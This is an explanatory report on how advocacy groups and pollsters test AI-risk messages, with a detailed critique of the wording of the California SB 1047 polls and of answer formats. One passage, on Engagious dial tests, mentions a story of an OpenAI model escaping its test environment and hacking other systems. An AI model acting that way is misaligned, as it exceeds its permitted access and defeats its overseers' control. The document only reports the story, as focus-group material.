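# The validity of AI risk message tests run by advocacy groups and pollsters

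## What an AI risk message test is and what it claims to show

An AI risk message test is a survey, experiment or focus group that measures how people respond to arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence. These dangers include lost jobs, harm to children and the loss of human control over AI systems. Advocacy groups, industry-funded campaigns and political pollsters run the tests to find persuasive wording. Many also publish the results for legislators and journalists as evidence of public opinion. These two purposes require different evidence, and much of the trouble with the tests comes from using one survey for both.

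### Who runs the tests

The sponsor of a test is the organisation that pays for or commissions it, and usually decides what to publish from it. One regular sponsor is the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that Daniel Colson founded to press for oversight of potentially catastrophic AI. Its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, a press release about a California bill, says that the field needs an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that the institute means to "pressure lawmakers to take action". The institute's *New Polling* (2026) presents figures from contested House and Senate races alongside a call for AI legislation from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an allied lobbying group.

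Groups on the other side of the argument also commission polls. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs (American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its rival Public First Action favours stronger safeguards and gets some of its money from Anthropic. Both groups commission polls to show that their advertising works, according to *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer. Pollsters aligned with a party also aim to find messages that help that party. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ends with a chart of how far each of more than a thousand videos raised support for Democrats. The Institute for Family Studies, a family-policy think tank, had publicly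 warned against stopping states from regulating AI before it surveyed voters on that question.

Most sponsors buy their respondents from an opt-in online panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys for rewards. Because people choose to join, nobody knows any one person's chance of selection. For the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), pollsters surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels over two days in June. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) lists four earlier AI surveys of its own, one of them with the polling company YouGov. Other firms sell the whole test as a product. Grow Progress' *Rapid Message Testing* offers results within 24 hours and lists unions, charities and the Democratic Party among its clients. The cost can be very low, as when Noah Wilson, an independent advocate of public outreach on AI risk, recruited 80 people for $125.71.

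Academics also run message tests, and theirs are not always better. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) review research on public attitudes to AI in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* They observe that surveys from outside academia often leave out the more robust practices of opinion research, but they also find that rigour varies widely between academic disciplines.

### Five formats

The simplest format is a **poll question that includes arguments**. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute told voters that government experts were testing advanced AI models before release. It added that supporters say this would catch serious risks, while critics say it could give the government too much influence and slow American development. Of those who answered, 59% supported the testing, 23% opposed it and 18% were not sure. The 59% is the level of support after a short briefing in which the sponsor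 wrote both sides' arguments. Because everyone read both arguments, the result cannot show whether either one changed anyone's opinion.

**Ratings and rankings** show the same people several messages and record which they prefer. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed voters five statements by public figures with the names removed. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. These figures don't show that the statements changed anyone's mind, because people who already shared the Pope's view would also agree with him. The statements also differ in more than their stance, since it is easier to agree that engineers should be conscientious than that a technology is the best thing civilisation has made. MaxDiff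 is a stricter variant in which respondents repeatedly pick the best and worst items from small sets. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used it to rank 18 messages for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk.

Researchers can also **ask people whether a message changed their mind**. In his pilot study, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts on AI risk and asked how it had affected their concern. Seventy-nine per cent said they were more concerned. To answer, they had to judge how worried they would have been without the text, which people can't reliably know.

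In **before-and-after measurement**, the researcher asks a question, delivers the message, asks the question again and compares the answers, so respondents don't have to judge how much their own views changed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used this method at a Harvard talk in which co-author Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. All of them had heard the talk, so there was no comparison group to show how answers would have changed if people had simply been asked twice.

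**Random assignment** provides the missing comparison. A computer decides by chance who sees the message and who joins a control group, which sees no message or an irrelevant one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, randomly assigned participants to read either one of three texts on the dangers of advanced technology or a magazine article about AI that mentions neither human-level AI nor existential risk. The choice of article matters because any result is relative to it. This article was about a way to block malicious uses of AI, so the control group also read about a danger, though a smaller one.

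Real studies mix these formats, since how people come to see a message and how the researcher measures their response are separate choices. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, an academic experiment from 2026, gave participants one of several reading packets and asked them questions before and after. One packet, labelled "Doomsday", held articles on severe risks to society, and the researchers included it to check that a single reading session could shift views enough for their survey to detect. Toscano and Stone randomly assigned voters to a hypothetical candidate with a given stance on AI, but they still relied on self-reports, asking whether the stance made voters more or less likely to vote for that candidate. They advise taking such reports "with a grain of salt", but then describe the results as genuine causal estimates. The design does isolate the effect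 of the stance on what people say about their vote, but it doesn't show whether their votes would change.

Dial tests are a qualitative variant in which members of a focus group turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script, then discuss it with a moderator. The research firm Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of these on AI risk. In the first, the script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which did not convince conservatives. In the second, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and saw what it calls a sizable persuasive effect. The story may well have caused that effect, but the firm had also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and had added an admission that the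 subject sounds like science fiction. Because several things changed between the two rounds, we can't tell which change was responsible. Dial tests are useful for discovering objections and phrases that nobody on the campaign had thought of, but they are of little use for quantitative estimates.

### Three kinds of claim

Sponsors use these formats to draw conclusions about how many people hold a view, which message ranks first, and how much a message changes views. The table shows which conclusions each format can support if the sample and questions are sound.

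| Format | How many hold a view | Which message ranks first | How much a message changes views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll question with arguments | Yes, for people who have just read those arguments | No | No |
| Ratings or rankings | Only agreement with each statement as worded | Yes, in respondents' own judgement | No |
| "Did this change your mind?" | No | Only on reported change, and only if chance decided who read what | No |
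| Before-and-after | Yes, from the "before" answers | Only if chance decided who read what | It shows a change, but not the cause |
| Random assignment with a control group | Yes, from the control group | Yes, if all messages face the same control group | Yes |

Surveys show which view is more common more reliably than they show how many people hold it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one, although the percentages depended on the wording. When Pew, a research centre, offered a middle answer, 37% chose it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. The claim that more Americans are worried than excited therefore holds across pollsters, but the 9% figure applies only to Pew's question.

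A ranking of messages by perceived persuasiveness, meaning how convincing respondents say they are, may differ from a ranking by how far the messages shift respondents' views. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* measured both. Each respondent gave a probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave the probability again. One argument was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third highest for being compelling and third lowest for raising the probability. With about 45 people per argument, those positions are mostly noise, and AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy. Still, if a remark about music can be rated third among arguments about extinction risk, the rating scale is measuring something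 other than the force of the argument.

### What random assignment adds

The third kind of claim has an exact definition. For any respondent, let Y(message) be the answer that person would give after seeing the message, and Y(no message) the answer the same person would give without it. The treatment effect is the average difference over everyone in the study:

treatment effect = average of [ Y(message) − Y(no message) ]

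Nobody can observe both answers for one person at one moment. What a researcher can observe is the gap between people who saw the message and other people who did not, and that gap has two parts:

observed gap = effect on those who saw the message + gap that would have existed anyway

The Harvard talk shows how large the second part can be. In the matched audience, 93% agreed before Soares spoke that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. In a 2023 national poll with the same wording, 70% agreed. If the audience's agreement would have stayed at 93% without the talk, the talk's effect was 3 points. Using the national poll as the baseline would put the effect at 26 points, but the other 23 would come from who chose to attend and whatever changed between 2023 and 2026. Kestin and Soares warn against comparing the audience and national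 figures directly.

Random assignment removes the second part. A coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, education or mood, so the two groups would, on average, have given the same answers if neither had seen the message. The people who saw it are also a random sample of everyone in the study, so the effect on them is an estimate of the effect on everyone. The researcher estimates that effect by subtracting the control group's average from the test group's. In Grow Progress's illustration, 56% of the test group and 38% of the control group support a cause, so the estimated effect of the message is 18 percentage points.

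That figure makes the method look slightly better than it is. The firm's sample results screen, on the same page, shows messages moving vote choice by two or three points, and effects that small are hard to detect. Random assignment balances the groups only on average. With 500 people in each group and opinion near an even split, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6 points either way. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way takes about 4,800 people per group. The groups also stop being comparable if people drop out unevenly, as when a frightening video drives more people out of the survey than a dull one does.

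A result has internal validity when the message caused the measured difference among the people in the study. It has external validity when it carries over to other people, places and times. Random assignment secures internal validity but not external validity. We may learn little about voters from an experiment on AI experts. Even when a panel recruits voters, it pays them to read a text to the end, whereas outside the study they could scroll past it. They also answer a few minutes after reading, and the effect may have changed by election day.

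### From the public to the published number

Errors can enter a poll through its choice of population, panel, respondents, questions, answers, analysis or publication. The population for the AI Policy Institute's June poll was likely voters, so somebody had to decide who counted as likely. The web panels contained only people who join panels, and some of those click through without reading. The questions included the sponsor's summary of each side, and the answers depended on the options offered. The pollsters then weighted the sample, counting some people more heavily than others, by gender, race, education, age, 2024 vote and performance on questions that check attention. Finally, someone chose which results to release. Dreksler and colleagues trace the difficulties of survey research to the sample and the content of the questions. When a sponsor pays for the test, the handling of the results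 afterwards is a third source of difficulty.

Random assignment cancels some of these errors but not others. If respondents tend to agree with any statement, both groups do so about equally, and the tendency largely cancels out when the groups are compared. Demand effects, in which respondents change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants, do not cancel out, since respondents may be guessing from the message itself, which only one group has seen.

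In a New York congressional primary in early 2026, a poll by Public First Action, which supported Alex Bores, showed him leading with 20% of the vote. A poll by Leading the Future, which had paid for attack advertisements against him, showed him at 11%, according to Transformer. Each result suited the group that released it, which is a good reason to check the polls' dates, samples and wording. But the sponsors' interests don't show which poll was more accurate, and both groups may have polled honestly.

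Critics of these tests have interests of their own. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, criticizes the Blue Rose survey as a messaging document for the Democratic Party. Some of its objections to the method deserve an answer, especially the charge that the questions force a choice between helping workers and enriching technology companies. Others are weaker. ITIF complains that Blue Rose played down an even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) and led with the 69% who expect AI smarter than humans to be mostly harmful. Blue Rose printed both results on the same slide, along with a third that ITIF omits, in which 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society. ITIF also objects that one of the tested videos claims AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years,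 a figure it says has no credible empirical basis. This is a serious complaint about the advertisement, but it does not show whether Blue Rose correctly measured the advertisement's effect on viewers.

A survey's wording, which readers can inspect, is better evidence of whether it is neutral than a sponsor's assurance or a critic's suspicion. As evidence that their survey was unbiased, Toscano and Stone report that several respondents accused them of favouring the AI industry. But people who detest AI might say that of any questionnaire that didn't condemn it.

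## How question wording moved support for one California AI bill

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill meant to stop the largest AI models from causing catastrophes. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, and the state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose poor safeguards led to serious harm or an imminent threat of it. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

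Between May and September, groups on both sides published polls in which support for the bill ranged from 28% to 82%. Few respondents likely knew the bill well. Most were probably judging the pollster's short description of it, so those descriptions need a close reading.

### Seven polls in five months

The first poll on the bill was David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, commissioned it, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect. The Center was a co-sponsor of the bill, meaning an outside group that formally backs a bill and campaigns for it. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) then ran three polls in July and August.

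In an article dated 9 August, the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, described the coalition it was leading against the bill (CalChamber, 2024). The polling firm Bold Decision began interviewing voters for the Chamber the same day, and *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* reports the results (Rosenblatt, 2024).

Two more polls followed in September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. YouGov surveyed voters across the country for Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, which published the questions and results as *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). AIPI ran a fourth poll, this time with questions that its founder, Colson, wrote with Dean Ball, a sceptic of AI regulation at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University.

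| Pollster or sponsor | Fieldwork in 2024 | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters, contacted through the voter file | 77% support, then 82% after more description |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians on web panels | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters online | 65% support, 25% oppose |
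| Bold Decision, for the California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters online | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| AIPI | Published in late August | Californians | 70% support |
| YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, online | 78% support, 12% oppose; 80% say "sign it" |
| AI Policy Institute, with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters on web panels | 62% support, 25% oppose |

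### Descriptions without an opponent

David Binder Research told respondents that the proposal would require companies developing "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" to test them for safety risks before release. If a test showed that a system could cause catastrophic harm, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The attorney general could hold a company accountable if it failed to test or to add them. The examples of harm given to respondents were disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid and creating biological weapons.

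This is a recognisable account of the bill's purpose, but it mentions no costs or critics. As the question was worded, anyone who opposed the bill would have been opposing a reasonable precaution against a disaster that a test had already shown to be possible. Google, Meta, OpenAI and a range of industry associations opposed the bill for a different reason. They predicted that it would hamper innovation because it regulated how companies develop models, and they wanted rules on harmful uses instead (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Someone who agreed with them could still have answered "support" to Binder's question without being inconsistent.

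The firm then gave respondents more information about the bill's core provisions, and support rose from 77% to 82%. The rise suggests the provisions themselves didn't put people off. Respondents hadn't heard a counter-argument, so the poll didn't measure how support would have held up against one.

Four months later YouGov used almost the same wording, but added an opening that said the legislature had passed the bill and that it could have national impacts because so many AI companies are based in California. The poll found 78% support, one point from Binder's figure, although the firm, the population and the bill's text had all changed. The match may be partly luck, but we would expect it if most respondents were reacting to the description of the bill.

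The 80% that supporters quoted came from YouGov's next question, which asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it and offered no "not sure" option. On the previous question, 10% had been unsure. Once they had to choose, the favourable share rose by two points and the unfavourable share by eight, so most of the undecided seem to have chosen "reject it". Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) used the larger figure in its title. Supporters then told influencers on their campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, that "80% of Americans support" the bill. YouGov had found that 80% of registered voters preferred signing the bill to rejecting it, having just read a favourable summary.

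Leaving out the counter-argument can also make a proposal look more bipartisan than it is. David Binder Research found support from 82% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans, and called this level of agreement rare in a polarised climate. When AIPI included the opponents' case in July, 71% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans supported the bill, a gap of 27 points instead of 9. Complaints about red tape and companies leaving the state would probably move Republicans more than Democrats. The July figure for Republicans may have been unusually low, though, since 57% of them supported the bill in AIPI's next poll.

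### The Chamber's question

Before asking about the bill, Bold Decision had respondents read a passage about prosperity. They read that California had long led the world in innovation, that many people believed AI would benefit consumers, and that unnamed experts expected AI to bring the state $400 billion in investment and "up to 11 million new jobs" within five years. Eleven million is more than a quarter of California's total population of about 39 million. Bold Decision then asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 80% said it was very or somewhat important. It next asked about the bill, which might hinder that goal.

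Bold Decision began its question on the bill by telling respondents that SB 1047 would create a new state regulatory agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". This exaggerated the role of the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that the bill still provided for in early August. AIPI described the division in its July poll as overseeing developers' compliance with safety requirements, which is a narrower job than deciding how anyone may develop a model. Wiener removed the division on 15 August, three days after the Chamber's fieldwork ended, as Maria Bustamante recounts in the legal newsletter IRIS. The amended bill set up a nine-member board instead, so the question's wording was also out of date by the time the Chamber promoted the result in late August.

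Next, respondents read that "small startup companies" could face fines of tens of millions of dollars if they didn't carry out orders from "state bureaucrats". This is the most disputed line in any of the seven polls. The bill applied to developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, which at the time exceeded the estimated cost of any known model, according to The American Prospect. The final version also covered those who spent more than $10 million adapting such a model. A startup with wealthy investors could spend that much, but nobody would ordinarily call it small. The line was also wrong about what triggered penalties. The attorney general could sue when a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, and the developer had either ignored its own safety plan or written one that fell below industry best practice.

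Just before answering, Bold Decision's respondents read that "some say burdensome regulations like SB 1047" could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. Some people did say this, but others disputed it, saying the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its offices. Several researchers at leading AI companies told Lovely that the idea of an exodus was nonsense. The question didn't mention these objections. It also didn't explain the bill's purpose, and the words "safety", "test" and "harm" appear nowhere in it. It closed by asking for a view "given everything you just read", so the answers would reflect the description respondents had been given.

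Twenty-eight per cent supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% chose "neutral". Rosenblatt's memo introduces these figures with the words "when presented information", which is fair. But its executive summary also says that likely voters "express great concern" that legislation such as SB 1047 may hamper innovation and damage jobs. None of the five questions in the memo asked whether respondents had this concern. The memo attributed to voters a claim that Bold Decision had presented to them.

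Support for state regulation can also depend heavily on a condition in the question. In the Chamber's poll, 51% of respondents said AI policy was best addressed at the federal level and 25% said the state level. A month later, in the poll that Colson and Ball wrote together, 47% thought California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws. These results are consistent, because a voter can prefer a national law and still want a state law if the national one never comes. A legislator who saw only one of the two results would misunderstand what voters wanted from Sacramento.

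### How AIPI's own questions leaned

AIPI did give respondents both sides' arguments. In July it told them that SB 1047 would require companies developing advanced AI to run safety tests, and would make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm "and they did not take appropriate precautions". It then told them that supporters say powerful models may help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that California must ensure developers are careful. Opponents, it added, say the law will harm innovation, create red tape and push companies out of the state. The last thing respondents read was the opponents' argument that such laws would fall hardest on small developers and on open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to use and modify.

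AIPI's question is much fairer than the Chamber's, but it still favors the bill's supporters. Its opening description looks neutral but includes the supporters' best point, that only careless companies would have anything to fear. AIPI also had the opponents accuse supporters of "fear mongering", while its supporters insult nobody. The accusation attacks people's motives without explaining what is wrong with the bill, and it may make the opponents look unreasonable. However, the opponents' argument came last, which helps them if people give more weight to what they read most recently.

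An anonymous Democratic strategist with no ties to the bill told Lovely that the Chamber's question was "really badly biased". The strategist thought AIPI's was "a much fairer question", though its choice of arguments was debatable. The wording of the two questions seems to support this assessment.

The most useful evidence on wording comes from inside the July poll, because there the same people answered every question on the same day. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives these results:

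| What AIPI asked in July | In favour | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support the bill? (just after the description and both arguments) | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Should Newsom sign it, if it passes? | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Should your state legislators vote for it? | 47% | 15% | 38% |

Support fell from 59% to 47%, below a majority, when the question changed from whether respondents liked the policy to what they would tell a legislator to do. Opposition fell from 20% to 15%, and both losses went to "not sure". AIPI did not repeat the description and arguments with the question about legislators, and a person may well like the sound of a law without feeling able to tell anyone to pass it. Among those who gave an opinion, support hardly changed, at 59/(59 + 20), or 75%, on the first question and 47/(47 + 15), or 76%, on the second. The poll is therefore decent evidence that the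 bill had more supporters than opponents among people who had read AIPI's summary, but weak evidence that most Californians had made up their minds.

The answer options also affected the results. AIPI asked the same respondents whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no "not sure" option, and 60% picked "just right". Many of them must have been among the 38% who couldn't say whether legislators should vote for the bill.

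AIPI's press release for this poll, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, leads with the 59% and also gives the 52%, but omits the 47% and the 38% who were unsure. In it, Colson calls the results a "decisive public mandate for AI regulation". *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that also wants AI regulated, describes the 59% as "broad and overwhelming support".

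Support in AIPI's polls then rose to 65% in early August and 70% later that month. In the Guardian article *Californians want controls on AI*, Lovely (2024) took the rise as a sign of the bill's growing popularity. But the first increase can be explained by a fall in the share of undecided respondents, from 22% in July to 10% in early August. Support went up by 6 points over that period and opposition by 5, while support among people with an opinion slipped from 75% to 72%. More people were choosing a side, perhaps because of news coverage or because the August sample included more people inclined to give an opinion.

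### Was the Chamber's poll a push poll?

Wiener objected to both the type of poll the Chamber ran and the accuracy of its question. He called the question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen", and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

In the strict sense a push poll is not a survey at all. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for American pollsters, uses the term for telemarketing disguised as research. In a statement first released in 2007 and updated in 2015, AAPOR describes calls that aim to sway large numbers of voters and so affect an election, with no real attempt to measure opinion. The warning signs include:

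- only one or a few questions, all about a single candidate or issue;
- descriptions that are uniformly negative, or uniformly positive;
- a caller who gives no name or a false one;
- a very large number of calls, often many thousands, with no random sample.

A typical push poll call lasts 30 to 60 seconds, according to *Push polls*, a warning from the Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers. The people behind the call don't need the answers, because they only want the voter to hear the accusation.

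Message testing can sound just as hostile, because a campaign has to read an attack to people to find out whether it will work. But the campaign reads it to a small sample to learn what they think. AAPOR puts the usual size at 400 to 1,500 interviews. It expects a legitimate test to ask more than a few questions, collect details such as age and education, and usually cover more than one candidate or both sides of an issue.

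By this standard the Chamber's poll was not a push poll. Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 people, put its name to the poll and reported the answers. Even if the question had turned all of them against the bill, they would have been too few to put noticeable pressure on Newsom. The poll does lack two of AAPOR's marks of legitimacy, because it gave only one side of the issue and did not use a random sample of voters. But most AI risk message tests, including AIPI's, also lack the second because they rely on opt-in online panels. The polls by David Binder Research and YouGov also gave only one side.

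The charge that the contents were untrue is harder to answer. AAPOR holds message tests to the same ethical standard as any other poll, and asks whether they contain "any false or misleading statements". Roll Call's *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll* (2017) is more lenient, saying that a serious poll may include explosive or even incorrect claims if the sample is small and the purpose is to learn how people respond. That standard may suit a private test of an attack advertisement, but it can't justify publishing the result as the public's opinion of a real bill, because people who read a false description were not judging the actual bill.

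Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from the bill's language. She highlighted passages on the penalties developers could face. The bill did provide for penalties, so the fines were not invented. Her reply doesn't answer the complaint about small startups, because the question left out the bill's training threshold. Wiener was wrong about the kind of poll this was, at least by AAPOR's definition, but he was mostly right that it described a different bill.

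Teri Olle, who directs the California arm of Economic Security Project Action, which backed the bill, called the Chamber's poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". Two weeks later, YouGov was running a poll for her organisation that described the bill without giving any argument against it. The description was more accurate than the Chamber's but just as one-sided.

### Why the gap is not a clean measure of wording

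The differences between 77%, 59% and 28% can't be attributed to wording alone, because the polls differed in other ways. They ran from May to September, a period that included amendments, endorsements and a lobbying campaign. Binder used the voter file and interviewed people by cell phone, by landline and online, in English and Spanish, while AIPI used web panels in English only. Some polls interviewed likely voters and others a broader group. The Chamber's poll offered "neutral" where the others offered "not sure", and a neutral option may attract people with weak opinions.

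AIPI's early August poll and the Chamber's poll are the best two to compare. AIPI finished its poll on 5 August, and Bold Decision started the Chamber's on 9 August. Both surveyed about a thousand Californians online before Wiener's amendments of 15 August, so the bill had the same text. Yet support was 65% in AIPI's poll and 28% in the Chamber's, a gap of 37 points. Among people with an opinion, support was 72% and 38%, respectively.

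Differences between the panels, or chance, could explain some of the 37-point gap, and AIPI's own series gives a rough idea of how much. Support moved by 11 points between its July and late August polls, though the first sentence of the August question, as quoted by The American Prospect, is the same as July's. If things other than wording can shift the result by about that much, they could explain a good part of a small gap, but it is hard to see how they could produce one of 37 points and reverse the majority. The questionnaires almost certainly caused most of it.

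We can't tell which part of the Chamber's questionnaire moved support, because it combined a passage on jobs with mentions of startups and bureaucrats and left out safety. The mention of a new regulator was probably not decisive, since AIPI found 53% in favour of the Frontier Model Division and 13% against when it described the office in neutral terms.

A pollster could have measured the effect of the wording at little cost by randomly assigning half of a 1,000-person sample to the Chamber's question and half to AIPI's. This would have estimated the gap in support to within about 6 points either way. To find the effect of individual elements, the pollster could have randomly included or omitted each one for every respondent. Testing three elements, for example the jobs passage, the startup line and a sentence about the bill's purpose, would take 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the questionnaire.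 The effect of the startup line would then be the difference in support between the roughly 500 people who saw it and the roughly 500 who didn't, averaged over the other variations. None of the sponsors published such a test, and they had little reason to want one because each already had a result that favored its position.

### Questions written by both sides

By September the bill's opponents were dismissing favourable polls as biased on the grounds that the bill's supporters had paid for or run them, according to Lovely's Guardian article. AI Policy Institute gives "criticism of past public opinion research" as the background to its joint poll with Ball, but doesn't name the critics or their objections. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which drew on anonymous supporters of the bill, instead presents the joint poll as a reply to the Chamber's. It calls the poll an adversarial collaboration, meaning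 a study that people on opposite sides of a dispute design together so that neither side can reject the method afterwards.

Colson and Ball's first question is drier than the earlier ones and omits the accusation of fear-mongering and the clause about companies that failed to take appropriate precautions. It describes requirements for developers of large AI models, including safety protocols, audits and certificates of compliance, and mentions the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. It first gives the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power within the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they consider essential for competition, innovation and safety research. It then gives the supporters' warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and their argument that California must make sure developers take precautions.

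After a sceptic edited the question, 62% of respondents supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among those with an opinion, 71% supported it, compared with 75% and 72% in AIPI's first two polls. The balance barely changed, which counts against the suspicion that AIPI had produced its majorities by slanting the wording. However, the amendments of 15 August may have raised support a little by making the bill milder.

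Writing the poll jointly settled a dispute between two people, but they still chose which arguments to include. Ball is a thoughtful critic with interests of his own, and he was far from the bill's most hostile opponent. After the veto he told Lawfare's podcast that transparency about safety plans was a good idea for the industry, and Astral Codex Ten quotes him calling the AI safety movement a long-term friend of technological progress. The fear that regulation will entrench large companies at the expense of open-source developers matters a great deal to people who follow AI policy, but an advertising agency probably wouldn't choose it to frighten California voters. The Chamber focused on jobs, fines and companies leaving the state, none of which appears in the joint poll's first question.

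Later questions in the same poll brought in more of the opposing case, and the lead shrank:

| What respondents weighed | Side with supporters | Side with opponents |
|---|---|---|
| The bill, with one argument from each side | 62% | 25% |
| A fuller set of arguments, including that AI laws should target current harms and leave long-term risks to the national government | 54% | 28% |
| Well-known backers and critics of the bill, with arguments about public safety, vague rules and the burden on startups | 48% | 33% |

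The arguments alone may not explain the drop. The last question asked which side people agreed with more, which is different from asking whether they supported the bill. It also named Elon Musk, Nancy Pelosi and others, and some people may have answered out of loyalty to them. Still, the figures suggest that some of the 62% might have changed their minds if a well-funded campaign had kept repeating the opponents' case. AIPI based the headline of its release, "2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it", on the first question. That is a normal choice, since only that question asked people directly whether they supported the bill, but it also gave the largest ratio of the three. The ratio on the last question was about 1.5.

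AIPI also kept control of much of the rest of the poll. Its release names no outside polling firm, and the web panels and weighting look the same as in its earlier polls. If the panel leaned towards people who worry about AI, Ball's help with the wording would not have corrected that. AIPI put the opponents' arguments last in July and the supporters' arguments last in September. Reversing the order for a random half of respondents would have shown whether it mattered.

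A better version of the remedy would let each side write its own argument, up to an agreed length. It would invite the bill's most committed opponents to take part, meaning the Chamber or one of the investors who lobbied against it. A firm that neither side had hired before would then do the interviews and randomise the order of the arguments. Respondents would still be judging a complicated law on the basis of a paragraph.

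One way around that is to give people more time. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, in October 2025, Stanford researchers brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss proposals in a Colorado AI law, then compared their answers with those of control groups. Such events can show what people might think after hearing the arguments. Someone still has to write the briefing, though, and the events cost far more per person than a web panel.

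## How answer formats and trade-off questions shape the result

The SB 1047 polls differed mainly in what pollsters told respondents about the bill. Pollsters can also change a result without making any argument, by changing the answer options. The AI Policy Institute demonstrated this in June 2026, when it asked the same voters more than twenty questions about AI policy, so the differences between questions can't come from the date or the panel.

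Take the idea that developers should hold off on more powerful AI until someone has shown that it is safe. AIPI asked about three versions of it:

| What AIPI asked | For holding off | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Ban more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or have no regulation? | 63% | 17% | 19% |
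| Ban more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or require guardrails? | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points between the second and third rows, where the ban's wording is almost identical but the alternative is different. The first version differs from both in content. An AI system could be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, and people can think companies should wait without wanting to criminalize going ahead.

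### Agreeing with a statement

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. People may do it out of politeness, or because agreeing is the easiest response to a question they have never considered. Researchers measure it by showing a random half of a sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Without acquiescence, the share who agree with the statement should match the share who disagree with its opposite.

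Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, repeated an earlier experiment of this kind with true-or-false claims about American elections. Some respondents were asked whether Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others whether he had not. On Cint, the marketplace that also supplied AIPI's respondents, people were about 12 points more likely to accept a claim when that meant agreeing with the statement they saw than when it meant disagreeing with the opposite statement. On a second panel with better response quality, the gap was about 5 points. Cruz and colleagues blame inattentive and fraudulent respondents for much of the problem on Cint, and found that attention checks did not fully solve it.

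These gaps give a rough idea of how far acquiescence could have inflated AIPI's results. Suppose that T is the share of people who really hold a view, and that acquiescence adds *a* points to agreement with any statement. Then:

agree with the statement = T + a

disagree with its opposite = T − a

gap between the two = 2a

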